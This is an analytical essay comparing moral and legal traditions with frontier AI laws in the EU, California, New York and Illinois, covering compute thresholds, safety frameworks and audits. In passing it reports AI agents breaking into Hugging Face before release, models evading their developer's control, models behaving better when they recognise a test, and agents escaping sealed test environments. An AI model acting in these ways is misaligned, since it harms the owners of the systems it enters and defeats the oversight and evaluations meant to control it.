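The *Zuo Tradition*, an early Chinese chronicle, records a related quarrel from 536 BCE. Zichan, chief minister of Zheng, had the state's penal code cast in bronze. Shuxiang, a minister in the state of Jin, wrote to him that once people could appeal to a written text, they would stop respecting their superiors and fight over its smallest points. Zichan replied that he could not provide for later generations and was trying to save his own. Company lawyers who search a statute for gaps behave as Shuxiang predicted. But Shuxiang was also defending officials' freedom to judge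 each case as they liked, which Aquinas's requirement that lawmakers announce their laws exists to prevent.

The thinkers whom later scholars called Legalists held that a ruler should not rely on people's virtue. Han Fei (died 233 BCE) wrote in chapter 50 of the *Han Feizi* that a ruler could not find ten people in the state who would do good of their own accord. He compared the ruler to a fletcher, who would not make an arrow in a hundred generations if he relied on naturally straight wood, and so straightens the wood with tools. The ruler's tools were clear rules with reliable rewards and punishments, which Han Fei thought even a mediocre ruler could use.

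The state of Qin used Legalist methods to unify China in 221 BCE, and its dynasty collapsed about 15 years later. Confucians blamed the collapse on its harshness, though historians also give other causes. Later dynasties kept Legalist-style penal codes and wrote Confucian values into them, as Qu Tongzu showed in *Law and Society in Traditional China*.

Neither argument fully applies to companies. A corporation cannot feel shame, though its engineers and managers can, and they care what colleagues think of them. Han Fei doubted that many people behave well unprompted, and it is fair to raise the same doubt about a voluntary code. However, he gave his ruler enormous power and proposed no independent check on it.

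### Reinhold Niebuhr on groups

Reinhold Niebuhr, an American Protestant theologian, was a pastor in Detroit from 1915 to 1928, while the car industry transformed the city. In *Moral Man and Immoral Society* (1932) he argued that groups are worse than individuals at checking their impulses, understanding the needs of others and rising above self-interest. One reason is that members' unselfishness can serve the group's selfishness. A soldier who gives his life for his country acts unselfishly, but his sacrifice adds to the country's power to dominate others. Groups also justify their interests in moral terms, and their members often believe these justifications. Niebuhr concluded that appeals to conscience would not produce justice between groups unless they were backed by pressure or coercion.

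An engineer who gives up her weekends to help her company win a race may be admirable, but her sacrifice speeds up whatever the company is doing. If Niebuhr is right, an outsider who meets thoughtful people at a developer learns little about how the developer will act under competition.

He applied the same suspicion to those who coerce others. In *The Children of Light and the Children of Darkness* (1944), he defended democracy partly because nobody is good enough to hold unchecked power. His suspicion would also apply to a regulatory agency, since it too is a group with a budget and a reputation to protect.

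Organisations can also behave better than the individuals in them, for example by requiring a second signature before a risky decision. Niebuhr admitted late in life that he had drawn the contrast too sharply, mainly by judging individuals too favourably. His correction weakens the comparison but not his case for outside restraint.

### Kant and Mill on what the law may compel

In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Immanuel Kant divided duties into duties of right and duties of virtue. Duties of right concern outward conduct that affects other people's freedom, and others may compel us to perform them. Duties of virtue require us to adopt certain ends, such as the happiness of others. Nobody can force a person to adopt an end, because force changes only what she does. Kant justified coercion as a hindrance to a hindrance of freedom, meaning that it stops one person from wrongfully restricting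 another's freedom. Keeping a contract, for example, is a duty of right. Keeping it without any threat shows virtue, but the other party is entitled only to performance.

Kant's division partly answers *Analects* 2.3, because a hospital needs a developer to keep its agents out of the hospital's computers, whatever the developer's motive. The division also fits the companies' promises fairly well. Using AI on society's greatest challenges, as they promised in 2023, looks like a duty of virtue, while keeping models out of other people's systems, as the 2026 accord requires, looks like a duty of right. The division is harder to apply to risk, because a developer that tests carelessly and harms nobody has not obviously hindered anyone's freedom.

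In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill held that society may compel an adult only to prevent harm to others. He would therefore have rejected the flogging Maimonides prescribed for people who endangered only themselves. But Mill thought "a definite risk of damage" to another person or to the public was enough to bring a case within the reach of morality or law. He did not think harm always justified a law, since society should allow fair competition even though the winners harm the losers.

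The last chapter of Mill's *On Liberty* discusses the sale of poisons, which have both innocent and criminal uses. Mill opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase, since this would make poisons expensive for honest buyers and sometimes impossible to get. He preferred warning labels and a register in which the seller records the date, the buyer's name and address, the quantity and the stated purpose. In the terms used for AI laws, he chose disclosure and record-keeping over prior approval. His reasoning depends on the scale of the harm. A register deters a poisoner who fears being traced, but it does little for the victims if a single misuse can kill thousands.

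### Hart and Devlin on enforcing shared morality

In 1957 a British government committee under John Wolfenden recommended that the law stop punishing private homosexual acts between consenting adult men. Patrick Devlin, a judge, objected in a 1959 lecture that a society needs a shared morality as much as it needs a government, so it may use the law to protect both. He would identify that morality by asking what an ordinary juror considered immoral.

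H. L. A. Hart, an Oxford legal philosopher, replied to Devlin in *Law, Liberty, and Morality* (1963). He agreed that no society could survive without some shared rules, such as rules against violence. But he saw no evidence that societies fall apart when people depart from conventional sexual morality. If Devlin meant only that society would change, Hart thought this was no reason to punish anyone. Parliament changed the law for England and Wales in 1967.

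Devlin and Hart would both have let the law prevent break-ins and mass casualties. Their dispute matters more when legislators want a model to express the values they consider right. A rule that chatbots must reflect the majority's views on sex or religion would need an argument like Devlin's, and its supporters could be in the minority after the next election. Hart's position would still allow laws that protect vulnerable users, because he accepted, unlike Mill, that the law may sometimes protect people from themselves.

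### Rawls on reasons that others can accept

John Rawls's *Political Liberalism* (1993) starts from the observation that free people will continue to disagree about religion and philosophy. Rawls thought they could still support the same political principles, each for their own reasons, and called this an overlapping consensus. When they argue about constitutional essentials and basic justice, they owe each other "public reasons", which people of other faiths or none could reasonably accept. In a 1997 essay, he allowed citizens to bring religious arguments into political debate at any time, provided that they offer public reasons in due course. He meant this as a moral rather than a legal duty, so it does not justify restricting religious speech.

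Some believers think they ought to base their political decisions on their faith. The Christian philosopher Nicholas Wolterstorff objected that asking them for a second set of reasons burdens them in a way it does not burden secular citizens. Rawls's proviso reduces this problem but does not remove it.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls also explained why fair-minded people might want penalties. Each may be willing to do her share only if she is confident that the others will do theirs, and public enforcement gives her grounds for that confidence. Two developers are in this position if each would keep a safeguard if it could trust the other to do the same.

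### What religious bodies have asked of governments

An April 2026 interfaith letter to Congress, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), comes close to what Rawls recommended. Its signatories, who included rabbis, a Catholic monsignor, and members of Latter-day Saint and Buddhist groups, called human life sacred. They also argued, without appealing to faith, that the Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons is vague and contains waivers, and that the Secretary of Defense can change it without asking Congress. They wanted a statute requiring a person to examine and approve each target that AI recommends, with possible allowances for emergencies and missile defence. The letter concerns the military, not AI developers, but a company can revise its safety framework just as easily.

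Two earlier letters concerned state laws. In June 2025 the Logos & Sofia coalition (2025), a working group of faith leaders, asked Congress to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation and not to tie broadband funding to it. Signatories included Abdullah Antepli, an imam, of Duke University, and Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals (NAE). The Senate rejected the moratorium 99–1. When supporters of preemption tried again through a defence bill, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), which had published the first letter, published a second in November. The group's press release, MacKenzie's *Coalition of Faith Leaders Oppose AI Law Preemption*, reports 43 signatories.

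Both letters supported a strong federal framework alongside state laws, on the ground that those closest to a community often understand its needs best. Catholics would recognise this as subsidiarity, although the signatories appealed to the American founders. The letters listed harms to children, victims of fake or non-consensual intimate images, and workers subject to opaque algorithms. Neither letter proposed duties for a developer that trains a dangerous model. The signatories also committed only themselves, so an imam's signature does not make a letter the position of Islam.

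The World Council of Churches (WCC), a fellowship of Protestant, Orthodox and other churches, has made some of the broadest requests for AI regulation. In June 2023 its central committee invited member churches to press their governments for "appropriate regulatory regimes and accountability frameworks" (World Council of Churches, *WCC expresses concern over unregulated development of AI*, 2023). In a 2026 speech to Religions for Peace, an interfaith body, WCC general secretary Jerry Pillay said that AI needs careful regulation by governments that cooperate internationally (World Council of Churches, *WCC general secretary address at the Religions for Peace 2026 International Council*, 2026). He also asked for legal frameworks that assign responsibility for autonomous systems to human beings, and supported a global ban on fully autonomous weapons. He said that the profit motive, if unconstrained,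 more often brings out people's worst instincts than their best, a view similar to Niebuhr's. In an earlier statement, the WCC was more cautious about legislation and warned that poorly drafted laws may add to miscarriages of justice (World Council of Churches, *WCC statement urges that technologies are placed at the service of people*).

American evangelicals have made less specific requests. The Southern Baptist Convention's *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies*, a resolution of June 2023, calls on civic, industry and government leaders to "develop, maintain, regulate, and use" AI with the utmost care, but names no agency, duty or penalty. In a 2025 open letter to President Trump, evangelical leaders supported AI tools that cure diseases but not "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control" (quoted in Perrigo's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical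 Leaders Join the AI Debate*). The request in the headline of The Christian Post's *Evangelicals urge 'AI President' Trump to launch advisory council* was for advice, although the letter's objection to such machines sounds like grounds for a prohibition. The National Association of Evangelicals holds that both federal and state governments have important roles in protecting citizens (*Faith Leaders Oppose Federal Moratorium on Artificial Intelligence*).

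Religious people who are alarmed by AI do not always support strict rules. A Baptist pastor in South Carolina, interviewed for Mint's *AI has a god problem*, preached that "AI wants to be God" but agreed with Trump that America should not slow down and let China get ahead.

Other initiatives address companies and engineers more than legislators. Christian and Jewish leaders signed a Joint Statement on AI ethics in Rome in October 2025, and participants at a 2026 summit in Athens reaffirmed its five principles: accuracy, transparency, privacy, security, and human dignity and the common good. The National Association of Evangelicals' *Athens Summit Moves AI Ethics From Principles to Action* lists the next steps as convening religious and technical communities, training leaders, and measuring how well AI systems match ethical and religious values. In October 2026, Gerrit W. Gong, an apostle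 of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, proposed a benchmark to test whether AI is trustworthy and has a sound moral compass. He also called for "new strengthened AI frameworks" to limit deceitful or power-seeking AI, but Church News' *Elder Gong proposes a new test for AI* (2026) does not quote him on whether the frameworks should be laws.

The organisers of the Faith-AI Covenant, a series of meetings between religious leaders and companies including Anthropic and OpenAI, deliberately chose a voluntary approach. Joanna Shields, a former technology executive and a partner in the project, said that "regulation can't keep up" and hoped for a set of norms that companies would abide by. At the first meeting, in New York in 2026, Rabbi Diana Gerson pointed out that "religious communities see priorities differently" (The Indian Express' *Tech is turning increasingly to religion* quotes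 both). Rumman Chowdhury, whose non-profit tests AI systems, called such talks "at best a distraction" from regulation and power, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic and OpenAI sit down with religious leaders to seek ethical advice*. She has a point if the covenant replaces legislation, but if it comes first, it could give legislators norms to work from, as the Rome Call did for Catholic teaching.

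Some churches have not decided what to ask for on AI. The National Council of Churches, a group of 37 American denominations, adopted four statements in October 2026, on religious freedom, the death penalty, Cuba and voting. It discussed AI at a breakfast roundtable and plans a longer gathering on guidance in early 2027, according to Episcopal News Service's *National Council of Churches adopts 4 statements on range of pressing issues* (2026).

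### Agreement on the norm and disagreement about coercion

All these traditions allow compulsion against people who seriously harm others. They differ more about how compulsion affects the people who live under it. Aquinas hoped that people who first obeyed from fear would come to obey willingly, while Confucius expected them to lose their sense of shame. Han Fei did not care how compulsion affected people's character, as long as they obeyed. Kant and Mill held that a law can be justified even if it improves nobody's character.

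This disagreement affects how to write a law. A drafter who shares Confucius's worry might require a named engineer to defend each release before her colleagues, so that conscience and reputation still matter alongside the penalty. One persuaded by Han Fei would put the same effort into catching breaches. The two measures are compatible, but an agency with a small budget may have to choose between them.

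If people from all these traditions agreed that a developer must keep its agents out of other people's computers, they would still have to choose how to enforce the norm. They could use an order that lasts until the hazard is gone, as in the Talmud, a salaried inspector like the muhtasib, or a register like Mill's. They could also require approval before release, which Mill resisted for poisons. To choose, they would need to know how quickly the harm spreads, whether an inspector could recognise a dangerous model, and how often a regulator would block a safe one. The 43 signatories of November 2025 did not have to answer any of these questions to agree that states should remain free to regulate AI.

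## Deciding whom the law covers and what it requires

The law has to say which companies are subject to inspection. Its definition must separate frontier developers from the thousands of firms that build ordinary products on their models, and a company must be able to tell whether it is covered before it starts training. Legislators have tried four measures: the computing power used in training, the developer's revenue, the money it spent, and what the finished model can do.

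### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of elementary calculations, such as multiplying two numbers, that a developer's chips perform while a model learns. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. A common rule of thumb for language models is:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

A model's parameters are its weights, and tokens are the fragments of text it is trained on. Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 50 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^12 × 5 × 10^13 = 3 × 10^26 operations. If 100,000 chips each performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, the run would take about 87 days.

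The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) favour training compute as the measure because it combines the size of the model and the amount of data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. Developers also plan their training runs in advance, so they know before they start whether the law will apply. The law can then bind them during training, which matters because a model can do harm before its release, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face before the company had released the model they ran on.

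The Commission concedes that compute is an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. Better training methods let a small model match an older, larger one, so a dangerous model can fall below the threshold. Governor Newsom made this objection when he vetoed California's S.B. 1047, warning in a message quoted by CSIS that a law aimed at the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security" while smaller, specialised ones proved just as dangerous. A fixed threshold can also cover too much, because a training run that is exceptional today may be routine in three years. And training compute leaves out the computation a model uses while working on a problem, which developers can increase to get better results from the same model.

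Outsiders also find it hard to check how much computation went into training a model. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed three models trained with more than 10^26 operations and around fifteen trained with between 10^25 and 10^26, according to CSIS. Those figures are estimates, and developers often keep the real numbers secret, so the list may well omit some of the largest models.

### Revenue and spending

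A revenue threshold exempts companies that could not afford the paperwork, and an accountant can check it. But a company's revenue has little to do with how dangerous its models are. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and nothing on sale would fall below any revenue threshold, even while training a model as powerful as its rivals'.

A spending test would cover that laboratory. S.B. 1047 applied to models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost at least $100 million in compute. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), the version of New York's law that passed the legislature in June 2025 covered developers that had spent over $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. A Michigan bill, still at an early stage when CSIS reviewed it, combines two thresholds: more than $5 million spent on the model and more than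 $100 million spent on the developer's models over the previous 12 months. CSIS thinks the bill is aimed at cheap but capable models like DeepSeek-R1, which reportedly cost only $6 million to train. The second threshold would also count the experiments that led to the final training run, which were expensive even if the run was cheap.

A fixed spending threshold gradually loosens as computing gets cheaper, unless someone lowers it. If the price of a calculation halves, a developer can train a model twice as large without crossing it. Companies could also argue about what to count, since a developer that owns its chips can put a lower price on their use than one that rents them. New York dropped its spending test from the final law.

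### Demonstrated capability

Since the worry is about what a model can do, a law could apply to any model that shows certain abilities, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon. It would then cover small, efficient models with those abilities and exempt harmless models, however large.

If a law covers models based on their abilities, somebody has to test a model to find out whether the law applies, and a developer with no duty to test may prefer not to know. By the time results are available, training is over and the model may already have had internet access. Models can also perform worse in tests than in use because the testers lack skill or time. The Commission thought it infeasible to list in advance the abilities that make a model general-purpose, and a list of dangerous abilities would be at least as hard to keep up to date.

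Compute works best as an early sign that a law may need to cover a model, which regulators can then correct by assessing the model's capabilities. The European Union does this, whereas California and New York combine compute with revenue.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. In its guidelines, the European Commission presumes that a model qualifies if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that took ten times as many operations does not qualify if it can only play chess. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

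The heavier duties apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk. Systemic risk is risk specific to the most capable models that significantly affects the EU market, because of either their reach or actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Under the test reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 51*, a model falls into this class if it has "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes that it does once its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. The developer can contest the classification. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, and can change the threshold as technology develops.

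Article 55 also requires developers of these models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and provide an adequate level of cybersecurity. CSIS observes that the article is broadly worded and gives no details of how to comply. According to the law firm CMS (2026), the 2026 amendments to the Act, known as the Omnibus, postponed some rules for other AI systems but left the main duties for general-purpose models generally unchanged.

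### The EU code and its signatories

The code of practice supplies most of the detail that Article 55 lacks. Independent experts drafted it with input from companies, researchers and civil society groups, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter concerns models with systemic risk. Under it, a signatory writes a safety framework and a report on each model and sends both to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers.

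The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to prove by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Bertuzzi (2025) reported at the time, in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, that Meta had declined to sign. Nvidia and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either. Of the six companies in the White House Accord, three signed the full code and one signed part of it.

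A company that doesn't sign the code is supposed to tell the AI Office how it intends to comply instead. Bertuzzi reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The accusation has some merit, since the code is voluntary in the way that a standard contract is voluntary when the alternative is negotiating every clause with a regulator. But the duties come from a statute that an elected parliament helped to pass, and a large developer can decline to sign, as Meta did.

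### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. AGORA, a database of AI laws, has the full text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The statute defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold that dates from a 2023 executive order by President Biden. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or has started to. A *large* frontier developer is one whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are the companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share an owner with it.

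A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, the measures it takes against them, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of using its models internally. Those internal risks include a model getting around the company's oversight, so the duty covers models that the public never sees. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

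The framework covers only catastrophic risk, which it defines using the same casualty and damage figures as the FRONTIER Act. The harm must come from a model that gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. EU law covers much more. The code adds societal risks such as large-scale manipulation, which, according to CSIS, no American state law on frontier models includes.

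Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must also publish a short report with each new model and report critical safety incidents. It must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against staff in safety roles who report dangers. A large developer's model reports must also summarise its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outsiders took part.

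The California legislature expected its definitions to go out of date. From 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change them. It must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify whom the definitions cover. Only the legislature can change them, which is slower than the EU's procedure but leaves the decision with elected members.

### New York's RAISE Act

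New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act on 19 December 2025 after agreeing with legislators that they would amend it. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley. The amendment repealed and replaced the original text, so descriptions of the 2025 version may not match the final law. That law, codified in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027.

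Much of New York's law copies California's word for word, including the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million and the ten subjects of the framework. New York requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, whereas California requires only a description of the developer's approach. Unlike California's law, New York's has no protection for whistleblowers, and it exempts accredited New York colleges and universities when they do academic research.

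New York also creates a supervisory office in the Department of Financial Services, which already regulates the state's banks and insurers. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement with this office. The statement lists the developer's significant owners and the people whom officials can contact. The developer must renew it every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. The New York State Senate's text gives the office no power to reject a statement because a model is unsafe, so the requirement is closer to Mill's register of poison sales than to a licence.

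The office can make rules to carry out the law and can consider further requirements on reporting and publication. If New York's frameworks have too little detail to be useful, officials can therefore ask for more information without going back to the legislature.

### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and to report the results to the science ministry. These duties apply to systems that pass a compute threshold, which a government decree sets at 10^26 operations. The duties are closer to those in the EU's Article 55 than to those in the American statutes, although the threshold is the same as the American one.

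China has no comparable compute threshold. Its 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in China, and providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. These rules bind Chinese frontier developers along with much smaller companies, but they largely exclude developers that only train and use models internally.

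### The three main laws compared

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting date | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Compute line | 10^25 operations, as a presumption | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Revenue line | None | $500 million, for the fuller duties | $500 million, for the fuller duties |
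| Capable model below the compute line | The Commission can designate it | Outside the law | Outside the law |
| Kinds of harm | Harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Same as California |
| Main duty on risk | Assess and mitigate systemic risks | Publish a framework and follow it | Publish a detailed framework and follow it |
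| Who can move the line | The Commission | The legislature, on yearly advice from a state department | The legislature, on yearly advice from the new office |

### Two developers with the same model

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, each train a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^26 operations and release it in the EU, California and New York in 2027. Alder's revenue in 2026 was $600 million and Birch's was $200 million. Neither company has affiliates.

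Both models used 30 times the compute at which the EU presumption begins, and revenue does not affect the classification. Alder and Birch must both notify the Commission, meet the documentation and copyright duties, and carry out all four duties of Article 55. Either can sign the code or show compliance another way.

Under California law, Alder and Birch are both frontier developers, but only Alder is a large one. Alder must publish a safety framework and follow it, include its risk assessments in the report on the model, and send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Birch does not have to write a framework. Its report must include seven items: the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages, the types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A reader could not learn from these whether Birch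 had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. Birch must still report critical incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, but the statute's civil penalties apply only to large developers.

New York divides Alder and Birch the same way. It also requires Alder, but not Birch, to file the disclosure statement and pay its share of the office's costs.

Birch's models pose as much risk to the people exposed to them as Alder's do, so only a difference in what the companies can afford could justify treating them differently. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the training run described earlier would cost about $417 million. A company that can raise that sum can pay a few people to write a safety framework. The revenue test makes more sense as protection for a firm that passes 10^26 operations years from now, when that much computing has become cheap. California's legislature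 acknowledged in the statute that models from smaller companies might one day need further legislation.

Small changes in the facts move the companies around:

- If Birch earned $510 million in 2027, it would become a large developer in January 2028.
- If a company with revenue of $400 million bought control of Birch, the two would have $600 million between them and Birch would count as large.
- If Birch had used 8 × 10^25 operations, it would have no duties under either state law, however high its revenue, but the EU would still presume systemic risk.

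Most companies that build on someone else's model are outside all three laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) confirms that businesses that only use, host or build applications on others' models are not frontier developers in New York. In the EU, a company that modifies a model becomes its provider only if it uses more than one-third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Suppose a third company, Cedar, downloads a model that took 1.5 × 10^26 operations to train and adds 6 × 10^25 of its own. That is 40% of the original compute, so the EU treats Cedar as a provider. The two state laws probably don't cover Cedar, because it has not itself used 10^26 operations, though its modified model could be more dangerous than the original.

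### A duty to keep one's word

Under the Seoul commitments, a company that ignored its own safety framework risked only embarrassment. California and New York also leave the company to write its framework, but they make it illegal for a large developer to violate it, and the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty for this and other violations.

Deception law covers some of the same conduct, but the state statutes are simpler to apply. An attorney general doesn't need to show that anyone relied on the framework or that it would have misled a reasonable customer. If Alder's framework provides for two rounds of testing before each release and Alder completes only one, it has broken the law even if no customer read the framework. A developer also can't avoid the duty by promising nothing, because the statutes require a framework and list the subjects it must cover.

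However, SB 53 lets a developer weaken its framework whenever it likes, as long as it publishes the change and the reasons for it. The law would not prevent a company from dropping a pledge to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

A company can also choose its words with enforcement in mind. A hypothetical developer, Alder, might write, "We will not release a model until two outside teams have failed to defeat its safeguards." Releasing a model after only one team had tried would clearly violate that promise. If Alder had instead written, "We will consider outside testing where appropriate," its managers could briefly consider testing and then release the model without it. Like deception law, the state statutes therefore give a company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises. Readers of the published frameworks can push companies to be more precise, because a vague document looks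 bad beside a rival's precise one. Whether that pressure is enough probably depends on how many customers, journalists and employees compare the frameworks.

### Whether the framework has to be adequate

ARI argues that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to "adequately address the risks" of frontier AI. If this is right, Alder could fully comply with the law by following a poor framework, even while its model remained dangerous.

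For California the criticism is largely correct. SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the company reviews the adequacy of its safeguards before it deploys a model, but the company does the reviewing. An attorney general could challenge an extreme case. The statute defines a framework as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks, so a document without real protocols arguably wouldn't qualify. A company that said its safeguards worked when it knew they didn't would break the rule against false statements. Neither provision covers an honest framework that is too weak.

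New York requires frameworks to be detailed, which makes a weak one easier to recognise but does not make it unlawful. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have gone further by forbidding a large developer to deploy a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendment removed that prohibition. The office has a power to add requirements, but the provision mentions reporting and publication, so it is unclear whether the office could use it to set a level of safety.

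Under the EU text, a developer that follows its own framework may still fail to comply. Suppose Alder's tests show that its model gives real help to someone planning a biological attack. Its framework calls for a simple filter in such cases, and Alder installs one, knowing that users can easily get around it. If Alder describes all this truthfully, it has satisfied California's law. In the EU it would still be subject to Article 55, which requires it to mitigate systemic risk whatever its framework provides. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to require further mitigation measures, and even to have a model restricted or withdrawn. These powers would make little sense if a developer could satisfy the Act by following any framework it chose to write.

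ARI's claim is therefore too broad. It was writing about federal legislation and may have meant only American law, in which case its claim is well supported. It could also reply that a law can require developers to mitigate risks without requiring them to mitigate enough. Article 55 sets no level of acceptable risk, and the code's safety chapter lets each signatory define its own criteria. The AI Office also prefers to begin with private talks, which it calls technical compliance dialogues, so outsiders can't easily tell how much it demands.

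These replies show only that the EU standard is unfinished, which is a weaker claim than ARI's. A signatory submits its criteria to the AI Office with its framework, and officials can dispute them. The Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, so a developer that thinks the Commission is asking too much can expect a judge to settle the dispute. A California judge would have no such question to decide under SB 53, because the only standard is the one the company wrote.

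A reasonable argument for California's choice is that when legislators don't know which safeguards work, requiring companies to publish and obey a framework produces evidence about what each company does. A later statute can then turn the best practices into general requirements. SB 53's opening findings include this as part of the law's purpose. The evidence so far suggests that the quality of companies' practices varies a lot. In a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, which CSIS cites, only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. The institute campaigns on these risks and may grade harshly. The index also predates both state laws, so it can't show whether they have helped.

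A drafter who wants an adequacy rule could use the clause that New York removed, or require developers to reduce catastrophic risk "as far as reasonably practicable", a phrase British law has long applied to employers. Either would let a court or an agency assess the safeguards themselves, not just the framework. Like any broad principle, either would work only if officials had the expertise to apply it.

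## Verifying compliance: audits, evaluators and incident reports

Officials who lack the expertise to judge a developer's safeguards can require the developer to hire someone who has it. Illinois did this on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), it was the first state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers. Most of the rest of the law closely follows California's and New York's laws (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

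### What an auditor would examine

SB 315, which is in full in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, lists what the auditor must report but leaves the procedure to professional standards. Suppose an auditor arrives in 2028 at Alder, the imaginary developer with revenue of $600 million. A thorough audit could go like this:

1. The auditor collects the statute and every version of Alder's safety framework from the past year, and lists each duty beside the record that would prove it.
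2. She compares Alder's list of models with its records of chip use, in case the list omits a large training run or an internal model.
3. She picks one release and follows it from start to finish. She reads the raw test results, checks that the tests came before the decision to release, and sees whether Alder did what its framework promised when a result crossed a threshold.
4. She tries the controls herself. If the framework says that agents under test have no internet access, she attempts a connection from inside the test environment.
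5. She compares Alder's security alerts and staff complaints with the incidents it reported to the state.
6. She compares the published documents with the unredacted ones, to see whether the redactions hide only what the law allows.
7. She interviews staff without their managers, including whoever has the power to delay a release.

She must then report whether Alder "substantially complied", explain any material deviations, and assess its internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people in charge have real authority. She must also describe her methods, name her team and disclose any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign the report.

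The fifth step goes beyond what Illinois clearly requires. The audit covers the section of the law on frameworks and publications, but the duty to report incidents is in another section. The auditor would check that Alder has a process for handling incidents, but the law doesn't clearly require her to check that every reportable incident was reported to the state. Oddly, Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law in place of its own only if the federal audits cover incident reporting too.

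### Following a policy and having a safe model

At the end of this audit, the auditor knows whether Alder kept its commitments, but she may still not know whether its model is dangerous. If the framework requires two rounds of testing and both took place on time, Alder passes, even if the testers were unskilled or the model behaved better because it recognised the test. Alder could also fail for publishing a document late, even if its model was harmless.

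Learning more requires testing the model itself, but test results also have limits. Suppose evaluators run an agent 300 times in a sealed environment and it never breaks out. If the true escape rate were 1%, the chance of no escapes would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the evaluators can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. But even at a rate of 0.5%, an agent that a developer ran a million times would escape about 5,000 times. The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in the test as it would elsewhere.

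According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of SB 813, a bill on AI auditors, defined a covered audit as either a check on compliance with state law or an assessment against an "advanced safety standard". The final definition covers only audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under SB 315, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the audit's result. But the developer can hire a different firm the following year, so an auditor that wants to be rehired may feel pressure to report favorably.

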